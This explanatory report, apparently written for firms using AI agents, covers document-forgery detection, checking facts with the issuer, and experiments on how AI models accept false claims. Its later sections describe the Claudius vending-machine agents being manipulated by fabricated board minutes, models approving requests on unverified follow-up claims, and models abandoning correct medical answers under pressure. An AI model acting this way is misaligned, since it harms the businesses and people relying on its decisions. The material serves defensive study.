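*DocForge-Bench* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on eight sets of altered documents without training them further. The detectors had to mark which pixels had changed. Many were quite good at giving altered pixels higher scores than genuine ones, but they marked hardly any as altered because the scores fell below the standard cutoff of 0.5. Forged areas covered only 0.27% to 4.17% of the pixels in these documents, compared with 10% to 30% in the photo collections researchers usually use. None of the detectors met the benchmark's modest standard for reliability, and receipts were among the hardest documents.

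Choosing a new cutoff from ten sample images can fix much of this problem. In representative cases, it recovered 39% to 55% of the difference between the detectors' actual scores and the best possible ones, which assume a perfect cutoff for every image that nobody could choose in practice. The benchmark measured how well detectors locate a change in a forged file, but not how often they flag a genuine one, which a firm needs to know when deciding which files to question. All eight sets are also older than AI editing.

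The most useful numbers for setting policy come from Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*. They used the same image models to make synthetic versions of 545 photographs of real documents and 545 ordinary photographs, then set each of six detectors to pass 95% of the real images. The best detector, DDA, caught 72.7% of the synthetic photographs but only 59.4% of the synthetic documents. The runner-up caught 51.5% of the synthetic documents, and the weakest caught 5.3%.

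*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports a much better result, with 95.77% accuracy on images from GPT-Image-2, a newer generator that makes older detectors less reliable. On several sets of altered documents, its detector averaged 78.7, compared with 67.4 for the best of three specialized detectors. One of those three scored higher on a set of altered receipts, 92.1 to 81.7. The result suggests that low scores are not inevitable, but a firm should test the detector on its own kinds of document before relying on it.

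Scam.ai researcher Simiao Ren co-wrote the loan study, *AIForge-Doc*, *DocForge-Bench*, *GPT4o-Receipt* and *When the Forger Is the Judge*. The company benefits if people and freely available detectors look inadequate, so these five studies shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. But two other groups also found that detectors miss many fake documents: Fu and colleagues, at Chinese universities and the technology company Baidu, and Das and colleagues, at institutes in India and Norway.

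### Why scores fall on new kinds of fake

Detectors learn the traces that particular forging methods leave. DocTamper was trained on documents edited by cutting and pasting, which disturbs the fine texture of the image around the change. In its developers' tests on similar forgeries, it reached an AUC of 0.98. AI editing creates the new text and its background together without leaving the same traces, so much of what DocTamper had learned didn't apply to the forgeries in *AIForge-Doc*.

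TruFor's score also fell, from 0.96 on an earlier benchmark of photographs to 0.751. But some of the drop may come from the switch to documents. Fu and colleagues' controlled comparison shows that this switch alone makes detection harder. They suggest this is because a page has large blank areas with few clues, while much of the evidence lies around the text. Detectors that examine only the middle of an image can therefore miss that evidence.

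Training on documents narrows the gap. Fu and colleagues trained a detector with attention to text-heavy areas, and it beat the previous best by 8.9 percentage points. But developers can't train on fakes from a generator that doesn't exist yet, so a detector's score on last year's forgeries poorly predicts how it will do next year. A firm that buys a detector should ask which generators it was tested on and when, and repeat the test whenever a major image model comes out.

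### What scans and screenshots destroy

A PDF downloaded from a bank contains selectable text, metadata and sometimes a digital signature. A screenshot of it normally contains none of these. Scanning a printout replaces the original digital traces with those of the printer and scanner. Saving an image again can also make detectors less accurate. Fu and colleagues cite earlier research in which many detectors fell to nearly 50% accuracy after light JPEG compression of the kind phones and websites ordinarily use.

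Photographing a screen leaves traces that software can look for, such as wavy interference patterns. *Receipt Replay OOD* (2026) provides a public test with 497 ordinary photos of receipts and 804 photos of receipts shown on phone and laptop screens. But plenty of honest people photograph a screen because they don't know how to download the file. The agent should ask for the original when one is likely to exist, and explain how to get it. If the customer can't provide it, the agent has less evidence to work with, but shouldn't conclude from this that the document is forged.

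Firms can also destroy evidence by shrinking or compressing uploads before anyone inspects them. It is safer to store the file exactly as it arrived and inspect all of that copy at full resolution. One detector in *DocForge-Bench* examined only the top-left part of large images, which left out about 79% of the forged pixels in the identity-card set.

### Where to set the cutoff

A firm that uses a detector must choose how suspicious a file has to be before the agent acts. A stricter cutoff catches more fakes but also flags more genuine documents. In June 2026, Das and colleagues measured this trade-off for four multimodal models and five specialized detectors. They used 560 photos of 140 fake identity cards printed on plastic, plus 136 images of genuine documents. None of the systems had been trained on the cards.

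| System | Fakes accepted at the default cutoff | Genuine cards refused at the default cutoff | Genuine cards refused if 10% of fakes may pass | Genuine cards refused if 1% of fakes may pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 26.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.1% | 0% | 51.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.7% | 42.2% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 2.9% | 96.7% | 100% |
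| Five specialized detectors (range) | 25.0–32.1% | 32.4–82.4% | 49.3–97.1% | 79.4–100% |

According to the survey's summary, even the strongest models accept more than 25% of fakes, though the detailed results include one figure of 24.3%. At the default cutoff, GPT-5 Mini accepted every genuine card but also more than a third of the fakes. Tightening the cutoff until only 1% of fakes get through would make it refuse almost all the genuine cards. None of the nine systems is safe to use alone at any setting.

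These multimodal models are older than those a firm would choose now, and newer ones may do better. A detector adapted to the documents it will see can also do much better than these untrained systems. Das and colleagues describe one that learned from the cards of just 50 people in each new country. Its false acceptance and false refusal rates both averaged 3.1% at the cutoff where they were equal. That test covered only color printouts and cards shown on a screen, which are easier to recognize than AI edits.

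Running several detectors doesn't solve the problem. If each of five independent detectors wrongly flags 5% of genuine files, about 23% of honest customers will get at least one flag. Detectors trained on similar data also tend to miss the same fakes.

### What inspection is good for

Accountants quoted by ICAEW still defend inspection. One specialist had yet to see an AI-made receipt that would fool them, and another said that logic remains a key tool if reviewers have time to think. Nobody can count the receipts that did fool the first specialist, so that remark is weak evidence about how many fakes get through. But both are right that simple checks catch careless forgers, and software can run most of these checks on every upload at little cost.

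Inspection is also a good way to decide which documents to check at the source. In the easy-forgery example, the vet receipt left a 4.7% chance that the claim was false. Suppose the insurer has a detector that does as well as DDA, catching 59.4% of fakes and wrongly flagging 5% of genuine receipts. The chance that the claim is false falls to 2.1% if the receipt passes and rises to 37% if the detector flags it.

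With the same query costs as before, a flagged claim is worth querying above about $12, and an unflagged one above about $250. Without the detector, the threshold was $109 for every claim. The detector lets the insurer query fewer mid-sized unflagged claims and more small flagged ones. The $400 claim is still worth querying after a clean result, and a flag still wouldn't justify refusing it, since 63% of flagged claimants would be honest.

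A clean result from the loan reviewers would be much weaker evidence. If reviewers caught 10.6% of forged receipts and never flagged a genuine one, a clean review would lower the chance of a false claim only from 4.7% to 4.3%.

If a better detector caught 95.8% of fakes and passed 95.8% of genuine receipts, a clean result would leave only a 0.2% chance of a false claim, low enough to skip the source query on a $400 claim. But forgers can switch to tools the detector wasn't trained on, so the random checks should include files that passed inspection. Source queries on those files will show how many false claims the inspection is missing.

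## Confirming a document with its issuer

After the agent decides to query the issuer, its question may reach the forger instead, or the answer may be about someone else. The agent will then record a false claim as confirmed, and staff will have less reason to look at it than if the agent had never asked.

### The procedure

The same steps work for a vet's receipt, a pay slip or a company's registration.

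1. Extract the fact that matters. A lender doesn't much care whether a pay slip is genuine. It cares whether the applicant has the job and what the job pays. The agent should turn this into a specific statement, such as "the applicant works at this clinic now and earns $5,200 a month before tax".
2. Identify who is entitled to know it. The employer knows about the job, and the bank knows which deposits arrived. A landlord's reference may mention the tenant's salary, but that doesn't make the landlord a source for it.
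3. Find a contact route that comes from neither the document nor the user.
4. Get consent if the law or the source requires it. The IRS, the US tax agency, gives lenders tax records only with the taxpayer's consent, according to IRS's *Income Verification Express Service faxing for participants*. If a couple applies together, each of them has to sign for their own records.
5. Ask for the narrowest answer that settles the question. The lender needs to know whether the applicant works at the clinic, not why they took sick leave in June. If a person will be answering, the agent should ask them to state the figure. A busy receptionist who hears "Is it $5,200?" may simply say yes.
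6. Match the answer to the person. A name alone is rarely enough. If an applicant gives someone else's Social Security number, a payroll database will return an accurate record of a stranger's job. The agent should compare the name and at least one other detail, such as a date of birth.
7. Record the answer, the source, the route and the time.

### Why the contact route can't come from the document

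Many documents include a way to check them, such as a phone number, a link or a QR code that opens a verification page. The agent shouldn't use any of these to query the issuer. If the document is forged, the forger chose the contact details and links, so the number may belong to an accomplice and the page may approve everything. The reply would be just as reassuring for a false claim as for a true one, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. Opening the link is also risky because the page may contain instructions meant to influence the agent.

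An issuer's reply can also be forged if it passes through the user. If a customer forwards an email in which the vet confirms the treatment, the agent has only received another document from the user.

US mortgage lenders already work under a rule like this. Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from lenders, requires them to find an employer's phone number independently, for example in a telephone book or online, before they call to confirm a borrower's job. Staff at the credit bureau Equifax also validate an employer's number and location before calling to confirm a job, according to Equifax's *Income & Employment Verification*.

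Looking up the employer online is the weakest of these routes, since a forger can put up a website for an employer that doesn't exist. It is safer to start with an official register or a contact the firm has dealt with before, and to use a website only if neither is available. The agent should call the main number and ask for the payroll office rather than whoever signed the letter. These checks don't help if the employer's owner is a friend of the applicant and vouches for a false letter, so for a small or new company the agent may need a second source, such as tax records.

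Ordinary code can keep the agent from contacting an issuer at a number taken from the document. If the agent's tool for contacting issuers accepts only a name and looks up the number in a directory that the firm maintains, the agent has nowhere to enter one from the document.

Freddie Mac's *Employed income documentation and verification requirements* (2017) is a good template for recording the call. Freddie Mac, which also buys home loans, made lenders write down the date, the number they called, and the name and title of the person they spoke to. They also had to name the third-party source of the number, so a reviewer could see that it didn't come from the pay slip.

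Freddie Mac also limited how old the answer could be. If the lender called before the borrower signed for the loan, the call had to fall within the 10 business days before signing. People can lose a job overnight, so an agent that stores "employed: yes" without a date will eventually rely on an outdated answer. It also helps to define "employed". Under Fannie Mae's rules, for example, a borrower on temporary leave counts as employed.

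### An income claim, worked through

Suppose that in November 2026 someone in the US applies for a car loan and uploads a pay slip from a dental clinic. It shows a start date in March and monthly pay of $5,200 before tax, or $4,050 after tax. The lender wants to confirm the job and the pay.

Besides calling the clinic, the lender can request a tax transcript, a summary of the applicant's tax records, through the IRS's income verification service. It can search The Work Number, the payroll database that Equifax offers to public agencies through *Social Service Verification*. Or it can ask the applicant to connect a payroll or bank account through a service such as Plaid's *Payroll Income* or *Bank Income*.

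| Source | What it returns | Published cost or delay | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax transcript from the IRS | Income that employers reported, or most lines of the tax return | $4 each; hours online, 2–3 business days by fax | The current job or this month's pay |
| The Work Number, from Equifax | Employer and pay, up to the last paycheck | Immediate; $22.95 to $59.95 per employer record for social service agencies, plus fees | Jobs with employers that don't send it data |
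| Payroll account, through Plaid | Job details and pay before tax | Immediate | Jobs outside the roughly 80% of the US workforce that it supports |
| Bank account, through Plaid | Income deposits, after tax | Immediate | Pay before tax, or whether a deposit was for work |
| Phone call to the employer | Whether the person works there, and sometimes their pay | Staff time | Whether the employer is a genuine business |

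The tax transcript is cheap, but it isn't much help with a job that began in March. The 2025 transcript lists the applicant's previous employer, so it neither supports nor contradicts the pay slip. According to the IRS's *Transcript types for individuals and ways to order them*, new wage data generally appears in the first week of February. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, warns that the data may be incomplete until July. Before the data loads, a request can return the message "No Record of return filed", even for someone who worked all year.

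The type of transcript the lender orders also matters. The tax return transcript, which the IRS says usually meets mortgage lenders' needs, shows what the taxpayer originally filed. If the applicant is self-employed, the income on it is still self-reported, although people have less reason to inflate their income to a tax agency than to a lender. The wage and income transcript shows what employers filed, so it is better evidence of a salary.

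The IRS charges its $4 fee even if it finds no record. It charges separately for each type of wage form, person and year, so requesting three types of form for a couple costs $24 per year of records. Small errors can add to the bill. Informative Research, which promotes a rival service, says in *Comparing Tax Transcript Retrieval* that a missing ZIP code digit or a mismatched name can get a request rejected, often without explanation.

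The Work Number has more recent data, because employers send it payroll records every pay cycle, according to Equifax. Tyler Technologies' *Verification Services Back-End Process* (2025) explains that a lender searches it by entering the applicant's Social Security number and certifying that it has a permissible purpose. A search that finds nothing doesn't necessarily suggest fraud. The clinic may not be among the 4.74 million employers that contribute data, or the applicant may have frozen their report, which anyone can do according to *The Work Number*, a page from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

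Equifax's published prices also discourage narrow requests. The last three months of records cost $59.95 per employer, but a complete history costs $22.95 per employer. If the database lists only one or two employers for someone, ordering everything is cheaper, and an agent that minimizes cost would collect years of data the lender doesn't need. Fixed fees add about $510 a year. These prices are for social service agencies. Jeter's *Employment Verification Updates and How to Think About Them Practically* reports that Equifax raised its charges for employment verification in January 2026, so a lender should get a current quote.

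The applicant's bank data is more useful in this case because it shows $4,050 arriving every month since the job began, from a payer with the clinic's name. Mastercard (2023) describes a report that automatically matches the net pay on a pay slip to direct deposits and identifies the employer's name. Mastercard's *Verification of Income and Employment* adds that the service returns the account owner's name and address, which helps the lender check that the account belongs to the applicant.

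But bank deposits don't show why the money was paid. When Plaid launched a new version of its income product, it acknowledged that deposits are messy and that software can easily misclassify a one-time lump sum. A borrower's associates can also imitate a salary by sending regular payments.

The agent gets the clinic's number from the state dental board and calls. The office manager confirms that the applicant has worked there since March, but won't discuss pay. The lender now has the employer's confirmation of the job and the bank's record of the take-home pay, but the $5,200 figure is still unverified. The simplest solution is to base the loan on take-home pay.

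Some applicants won't want to connect an account. Plaid suggests offering them Document Income, which it lists as one of three ways to verify income. This product extracts figures from pay slips and bank statements that the user uploads, but doesn't confirm them. The agent should set the verification status according to where the data came from, whatever the product is called. Forgers will choose the upload option if it leads to the same decision as connecting an account, so the lender should call the employer after an upload. The lender shouldn't hold a refusal to connect against the applicant, since plenty of honest people don't want to share their banking history.

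### Documents that carry their own proof

If the issuer has digitally signed a document, an agent can check it without contacting anyone. The issuer calculates the signature from the content using a secret *private key*, and publishes a matching *public key*. Software can use the public key to check that the private key produced the signature and that the content hasn't changed since.

This calculation doesn't establish whose key it was, so the agent also needs a *certificate*, a file that links a public key to a name. Anyone can make a certificate with a famous bank's name on it, so a certificate inside an upload deserves no more trust than a phone number printed on the page. *Know Your Contract* (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon et al., 2026) distinguishes *verification*, the calculation itself, from *validation*, which also covers whether the certificate traces back to a trusted authority and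 whether anyone has revoked it.

The agent needs a list of trusted issuers from an independent source. In the EU, each member state publishes a list of approved certificate providers, and the European Commission publishes a list of those lists. The agent must also check that the signer is the right one for the fact in question, since a software company's valid certificate doesn't confirm a bank balance.

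The signed material an agent is likely to receive includes *verifiable credentials*, which are signed statements about a person, usually kept in a digital wallet. It also includes *Content Credentials*, which follow a standard from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies.

| Material | What a valid signature establishes | Connection to the person presenting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed PDF | The certificate's owner signed this version of the file | None, since anyone can forward it |
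| Verifiable credential | The issuer made these statements about the subject | The wallet can prove that it holds a key the issuer linked to the credential |
| Mobile driving license | The licensing authority issued these details to this phone | The phone proves that it holds the right key, and a checker can compare the photo with the person |
| C2PA Content Credentials | A particular device or program signed this history of the image | Usually none |

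Some programs can add content to a PDF after someone has signed it, so the agent should use signature-checking software to confirm that the signature covers the whole file. A language model can't check this from an image of the page, because a "Digitally signed" badge is only a picture.

A verifiable credential or mobile license is harder to misuse than a signed PDF. The wallet or phone can use a key to sign something unique to the current request, so a thief who copies the data but not the key can't answer. Verifiable credentials have this protection only if the issuer linked them to a key. The wallet or phone can also reveal one fact, such as that the holder is over 18, and keep the rest private. A screenshot of a mobile license may look identical to the real thing but has none of this protection. The key shows that the right phone is present but not who is holding it, so a firm opening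 an account will need further checks, which identity rules may also require.

Issuers need a way to withdraw what they have signed, in case someone steals a signing key or a driver has their license revoked. Many certificates and credentials include the address of a status list that the agent can check. Mobile licenses often rely on short validity periods, after which the phone has to fetch new data. If the agent can't reach the status list, it hasn't finished the check and shouldn't record the document as valid. A signed bank statement still passes this check long after the account is empty, so the agent also needs to look at its date.

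A valid signature doesn't prove that a document's content is true, since the owner of a shell company can sign false pay slips. The World Wide Web Consortium warns in its verifiable credentials standard that verifying a credential doesn't assess whether its claims are true. Content Credentials are even weaker evidence of a purchase, because a camera can sign a genuine photo of a fake receipt.

A missing signature also proves little, because most genuine documents never had one, scans and screenshots don't preserve it, and many websites strip Content Credentials from images. If an issuer signs everything it sends and the customer can't find the original download, the agent should check with the issuer. It should also do so when a signature is broken, since merging two statements into one PDF is enough to break a signature.

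### When the source is wrong

An official register may contain false entries, especially if nobody checks what people file. Companies House's *How we're reforming the powers of the registrar* (2021) explained that the UK registrar had to accept documents in good faith and had no power to query them. If an agent had looked up a company's director at that time to check a suspicious invoice, the person who wrote the invoice might also have filed the register entry.

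Companies House gained stronger powers in March 2024. Over the following year, it queried and removed false or misleading information affecting 100,400 companies and rejected more than 10,200 suspicious applications, according to its *Then and now* (2025). In one investigation of cloned restaurant companies, it removed 965 companies and 2,895 fraudulent appointments. An agent checking one of these companies before its removal would have found it on the register.

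Since November 18, 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity, and Companies House phased in the requirement for existing directors over the following year. *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reports more than 12 million verified appointments and over 75,000 corrections to personal data. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 88.1% of live companies had complied by November 11, with a further 11.4% still on a route to compliance or enforcement. Companies House plans to add notes to the public register where people have missed the deadline, which should help agents spot them.

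The reform makes it harder to hide behind an invented director, but it doesn't establish that a company trades or that anyone did the work on its invoices. A real person can verify their identity and then run a shell company, though investigators will at least know who that person is.

The reform also introduced a new source of error. On March 13, 2026, Companies House learned that people logged in to its filing service might be able to change another company's details. It closed the service that afternoon and reopened it three days later. The flaw came from an October 2025 update and may have allowed unauthorized filings, including changes of director, according to *WebFiling security issue*, a note by the law firm HSF Kramer. A firm that recorded the date of each register lookup can find and repeat those made between the update and the closure. A firm that stored only "director: confirmed"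 can't tell which lookups to repeat.

Even accurate data goes out of date. A tax return transcript doesn't show changes the taxpayer made after filing, and a payroll record retrieved today may describe last month's job. The agent should therefore record the date of the data as well as when the source answered. Wrong matches can do more harm, as with HMRC's travel records. If the source returns a similar name but a different date of birth, the agent should ask for another identifier before drawing any conclusion.

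### When the source has no record

A missing record means more when the source has better coverage. Suppose 5% of applicants invent their jobs, and a payroll database covers 80% of real jobs and none of the invented ones. Only 21% of the applicants without a record will have lied. If the database covers 99% of real jobs, the figure is 84%. A dental clinic's absence from a commercial payroll database isn't a serious problem, but a UK limited company's absence from the company register is, because every such company has to be on it.

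AI models can make the opposite mistake and treat a missing record as confirmation. In November 2026, Shah, Kakade and Patel tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify* with four models judging another system's answers. Each answer cited an internet standard, and the judge had to notice if a newer standard had replaced it. The judge saw the title, date and summary of both standards, but the researchers had removed any sentence that stated the replacement. In some runs, the judge also received a line from a record showing whether the cited standard was still in force.

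With a correct record, the judges caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Incomplete record: "in force" | Incomplete record: "no replacement recorded" | Incomplete record, labeled as an unverified note | Incomplete record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
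| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. When they missed an outdated citation, they usually passed the answer without comment. The phrase "no replacement recorded" was true but barely helped. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete let three of them catch most or all of the outdated citations it had made them miss, but the warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer standard had updated but not replaced, up from none without the warning.

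The researchers also gave the judges a way to report that the record conflicted with the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 outdated standards, but no other judge did so for more than three. So the reply format wasn't the only reason most of the judges didn't report conflicts.

The drop appeared again when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements. Both rounds together cover only 36 distinct replacements from one collection of standards, and newer models may behave differently. The results show that an incomplete record can lead a model to disregard evidence it would otherwise have used, without disclosing this. They don't justify trusting documents over registers, because the texts in this test were reliable and the record was wrong, whereas a forged upload may contradict an accurate register.

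"No record found" must be a separate answer from "confirmed" and "false". The tool that queries the source should return one of a fixed set of answers, and ordinary code should set the verification status from that answer.

| Answer | Example | Verification status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed | The clinic's payroll office gives the same figure | Confirmed, with the source and date |
| Contradicted | The clinic reports that the applicant left in June | Contradicted by the clinic, with the date |
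| No record found | The payroll database has no entry for the applicant | Unverified |
| Uncertain match | The name matches but the date of birth doesn't | Unverified |
| No answer | The service is down or the clinic hasn't replied | Unverified |

The status should also record why the document wasn't confirmed, because the agent should retry after an outage but look for a different source after a search that found nothing. When the agent passes the result to another model or to a person, it should include what the source covers: "The payroll database has no record of this job, but many small employers don't send it data." A firm should test this wording on its own model, since the warning in the experiment barely helped Gemma and increased false alarms in the other three models.

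## How readily AI models accept false documents and claims

Querying the source only helps if the agent does it, and an agent whose model accepts a customer's file as proof will approve the case without checking. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that some models often accept false claims and others almost never do, and that it can depend on when in the conversation a claim arrives.

### The vending-machine trial

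In mid-November 2025, The Wall Street Journal let an AI agent called Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. Anthropic supplied the agent, and the startup Andon Labs set up the machine. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and haggled with customers on Slack. It was told to make a profit, but the staff talked it into giving nearly everything away, according to the newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

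The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When one journalist claimed it was breaking a nonexistent company rule and demanded that it stop charging, it cut every price to zero.

The second version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had an AI "CEO", Seymour Cash, to supervise it. The reporter Katherine Long showed Claudius a fake PDF in which the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission was to bring fun to the newspaper's employees. She also wrote minutes of a board meeting that never happened, in which the board suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales.

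Claudius initially warned Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, and Seymour told Claudius to ignore them until one of four named staff members confirmed the meeting. But after more discussion between the two agents, Seymour accepted the board's decision and everything was free again. The newspaper doesn't mention anyone confirming the meeting, and nothing in the system required the agents to wait for confirmation.

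Anthropic and Andon Labs told the newspaper that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. They also said that this version of the model had fewer guardrails than the one Claude's users get. In *Project Vend* (December 18, 2025), Anthropic suspected that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful. It added that Seymour had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model. A firm that uses one copy of a model to check another should expect the same problem.

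The report describes no fixes in response to the newspaper's trial. The improvements it lists, such as better tools and the AI CEO, were already part of the setup that the journalists defeated, and Anthropic had added no new defenses against manipulation. One of the most effective improvements was a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. An agent that handles documents could follow a similar procedure to confirm facts.

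In this single trial, a newsroom full of people tried to break a toy business for fun. It shows that a forged document can work on an agent that has already called it a forgery, but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

### The follow-up effect

A customer asks their home insurer to pay for a stand mixer and a dozen plates that broke when a cabinet came off the kitchen wall. The rules require proof of ownership or value, and the insurer's records contain none, so its AI reviewer denies the claim. The customer replies that they have attached the store receipt. There is no attachment, but the reviewer approves the claim because "the customer has now supplied a store receipt".

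Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in a November 2026 experiment reported in *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). When the researchers put the same message into a fresh copy of the claim, the model denied the claim and pointed out that nobody had verified the receipt.

The experiment used 130 requests from retail, insurance, banking and university administration. In each, a verified fact sheet listed a required item as missing, so the request failed exactly one written rule. The reviewer also saw a note from the customer, labeled as the customer's own words and not a verified fact. The reviewer's instructions were to apply the rules to the verified facts, so any approval based on the note was a mistake. Two people checked a sample of 53 cases, including some that clearly met every rule, and agreed with the intended decision every time.

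Yao and colleagues first tested what a customer could achieve with a single note. When the models answered without *reasoning* (intermediate steps written before the answer), a made-up fact that filled the gap raised wrong approvals by 5.7 to 22.1 percentage points. Arguments, emotional appeals and insults raised them by at most 3.1 points in any test.

The researchers then moved the made-up fact around without changing its wording. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model wrongly approved.

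| Model | Reasoning | Only note in a new request | Second note in the request | Separate message after "Noted." | Reply to a denial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Off | 39.2 | 52.4 | 74.5 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | On | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Off | 19.6 | 46.4 | 62.1 | 36.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 8.6 | 18.5 | 28.4 | 44.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On | 3.0 | 7.8 | 13.8 | 22.4 |
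| Seed-2.0-Mini | Off | 36.2 | 43.6 | 43.1 | 80.3 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | On | 46.7 | 51.4 | 94.4 | 95.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the second note and the separate message. In both cases the reviewer sees the original note and the made-up fact before making a decision, but the separate message arrives after a scripted reply of "Noted." The separate message led to more approvals in six of the seven rows, by up to 43 points. When the researchers repeated this comparison, the gap appeared again for DeepSeek, Luna and Seed with reasoning. For Haiku it was too small to rule out chance.

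In every row of the table, a claim succeeded more often when it came in reply to a denial than when it came in a new request, by 14 to 49 percentage points. The reply had to contain a new fact, since polite requests to reconsider and emotional appeals succeeded at most 1.9% of the time.

The frontier model GPT-6.1-Sol, which the table leaves out, approved none of the requests in any version of the test. This result may look somewhat better than it should, because the researchers kept only cases that GPT-6.1-Sol and another model had judged as intended. However, GPT-6.1-Sol didn't see the made-up facts when it made those judgments.

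Two controls help explain the gap. One gave the separate message and the second note identical labels, because the first had been headed as a reply and the other as an additional note. Gaps of 21 to 41 points remained for DeepSeek and Luna without reasoning and for Seed with it. But these models were reacting to different things. DeepSeek approved more requests only when the reviewer's "Noted." came before the claim, while for Seed, putting the claim in its own message was enough to produce most of the gap.

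The second control ended the conversation with a line stating that someone had rechecked the records after the customer's latest message and found them unchanged. With this line, only Seed with reasoning still had a significant gap, of 35.5 points. The line also reduced approvals when the claim was in a new request, from 19.6% to 1.3% for Luna.

### What a better prompt can fix

The line about unchanged records also works as a defense. Yao and colleagues also tried a general instruction telling the reviewer to treat everything the customer writes as an unverified claim and to decide only on the fact sheet. The next table shows wrong approvals as percentages. The first three columns of figures cover replies to a denial. The last column covers replies sent after the reviewer had instead promised to consider any additional information before deciding.

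| Model | Reasoning | No defense | "Records unchanged" line | Instruction | Instruction, after the promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Off | 85.4 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | On | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Off | 36.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 44.0 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On | 22.4 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
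| Seed-2.0-Mini | Off | 80.3 | 61.0 | 58.7 | 66.5 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | On | 95.3 | 74.8 | 40.7 | 61.2 |

The instruction cut approvals after a denial to 5.2% or less for three of the four model families. It is easy to add and worth including, but it didn't fix the problem in Seed, and a friendly promise from the reviewer undid much of its effect on DeepSeek without reasoning. An agent should therefore avoid promising customers that it will consider whatever they send, but it can say that it will check any new information with the source.

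The instruction did not make the reviewers stricter on 15 requests that clearly qualified. The seven combinations of model and reasoning setting approved 205 of 210 without the instruction and 207 with it. But when the fact sheet itself confirmed the missing item, the instruction lowered Haiku's approval rate from 86.2% to 76.7% without reasoning, and from 93.1% to 86.2% with reasoning.

Haiku also approved less often when the confirmation arrived as a message in the conversation, headed as an update to the fact sheet. Approvals fell from 97.0% to 75.0% with reasoning on, and from 92.7% to 84.5% without it. The lower rate is partly sensible, since a customer could type the same heading. A firm can avoid the problem by having its own software add confirmed facts to the fact sheet. The software should add the "records unchanged" line only after it has checked the records.

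The experiment leaves out much of what a real agent does. Each reviewer was a single model call with no tools and no files to open. It had to approve or deny the request, whereas a good agent would ask to see the receipt. Every request also lacked exactly one item, so one false claim was always enough. Approval rates in practice could be quite different, but a firm that tests its agent only with complete, one-message requests will probably underestimate how easily customers can mislead it.

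### Doubts that don't change the decision

*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested four fairly small open models that read both images and text, including one trained for medicine. The models answered 400 yes-or-no questions about real medical scans, such as whether both kidneys are visible. If a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite answer for up to ten messages. In half of the conversations, the user attached an image of a forged prescription that gave the wrong answer as its diagnosis.

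Across both kinds of conversation, the models gave up 80.1% of their correct answers. Mere insistence was often enough, and the prescription made a significant difference in only 4 of 12 comparisons. It could also work in either direction:

- Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave up 45.9% of its correct answers when the user just insisted, and 89.6% when the user also attached the prescription.
- Qwen3-VL-8B gave up 77.7% when the user claimed the support of medical specialists. With the prescription, this fell to 50.9%.

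The forged prescription may have prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to re-examine the scan. When its first answer was wrong and the user agreed with that answer, the model corrected itself 47% of the time without the prescription and 70% of the time with it. An insurer's AI agent usually has nothing comparable to the scan to re-examine.

The models often rejected the prescription in words, for example by saying that it couldn't override the scan, but then adopted its answer. In 915 conversations without any warning about forgeries, a model rejected the prescription while still giving the correct answer, but in 40% of these it later switched to the wrong one. The rate was 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Sometimes a model did both in one reply, calling the diagnosis a fictional placeholder and then giving it as its answer.

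Telling the models that the documents were synthetic generally made Qwen3-VL-8B more resistant. But under the simple-insistence script, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave in to the prescription more often, in 99.6% of cases instead of 89.4%. The models were also told that no answer would affect real care, so it isn't clear which statement mattered.

These results may not apply to larger models. The prescription was also crude, with placeholder names, and a realistic one might be harder to reject. The user's messages also mentioned the prescription, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the image from that of the text.

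A smaller study found a similar shift from doubt to acceptance in some models. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the claim. The user then asked each model to write a test to verify it. Claude declined, and ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that the answers couldn't prove who someone was. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote the test, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers drew on public information about the models.

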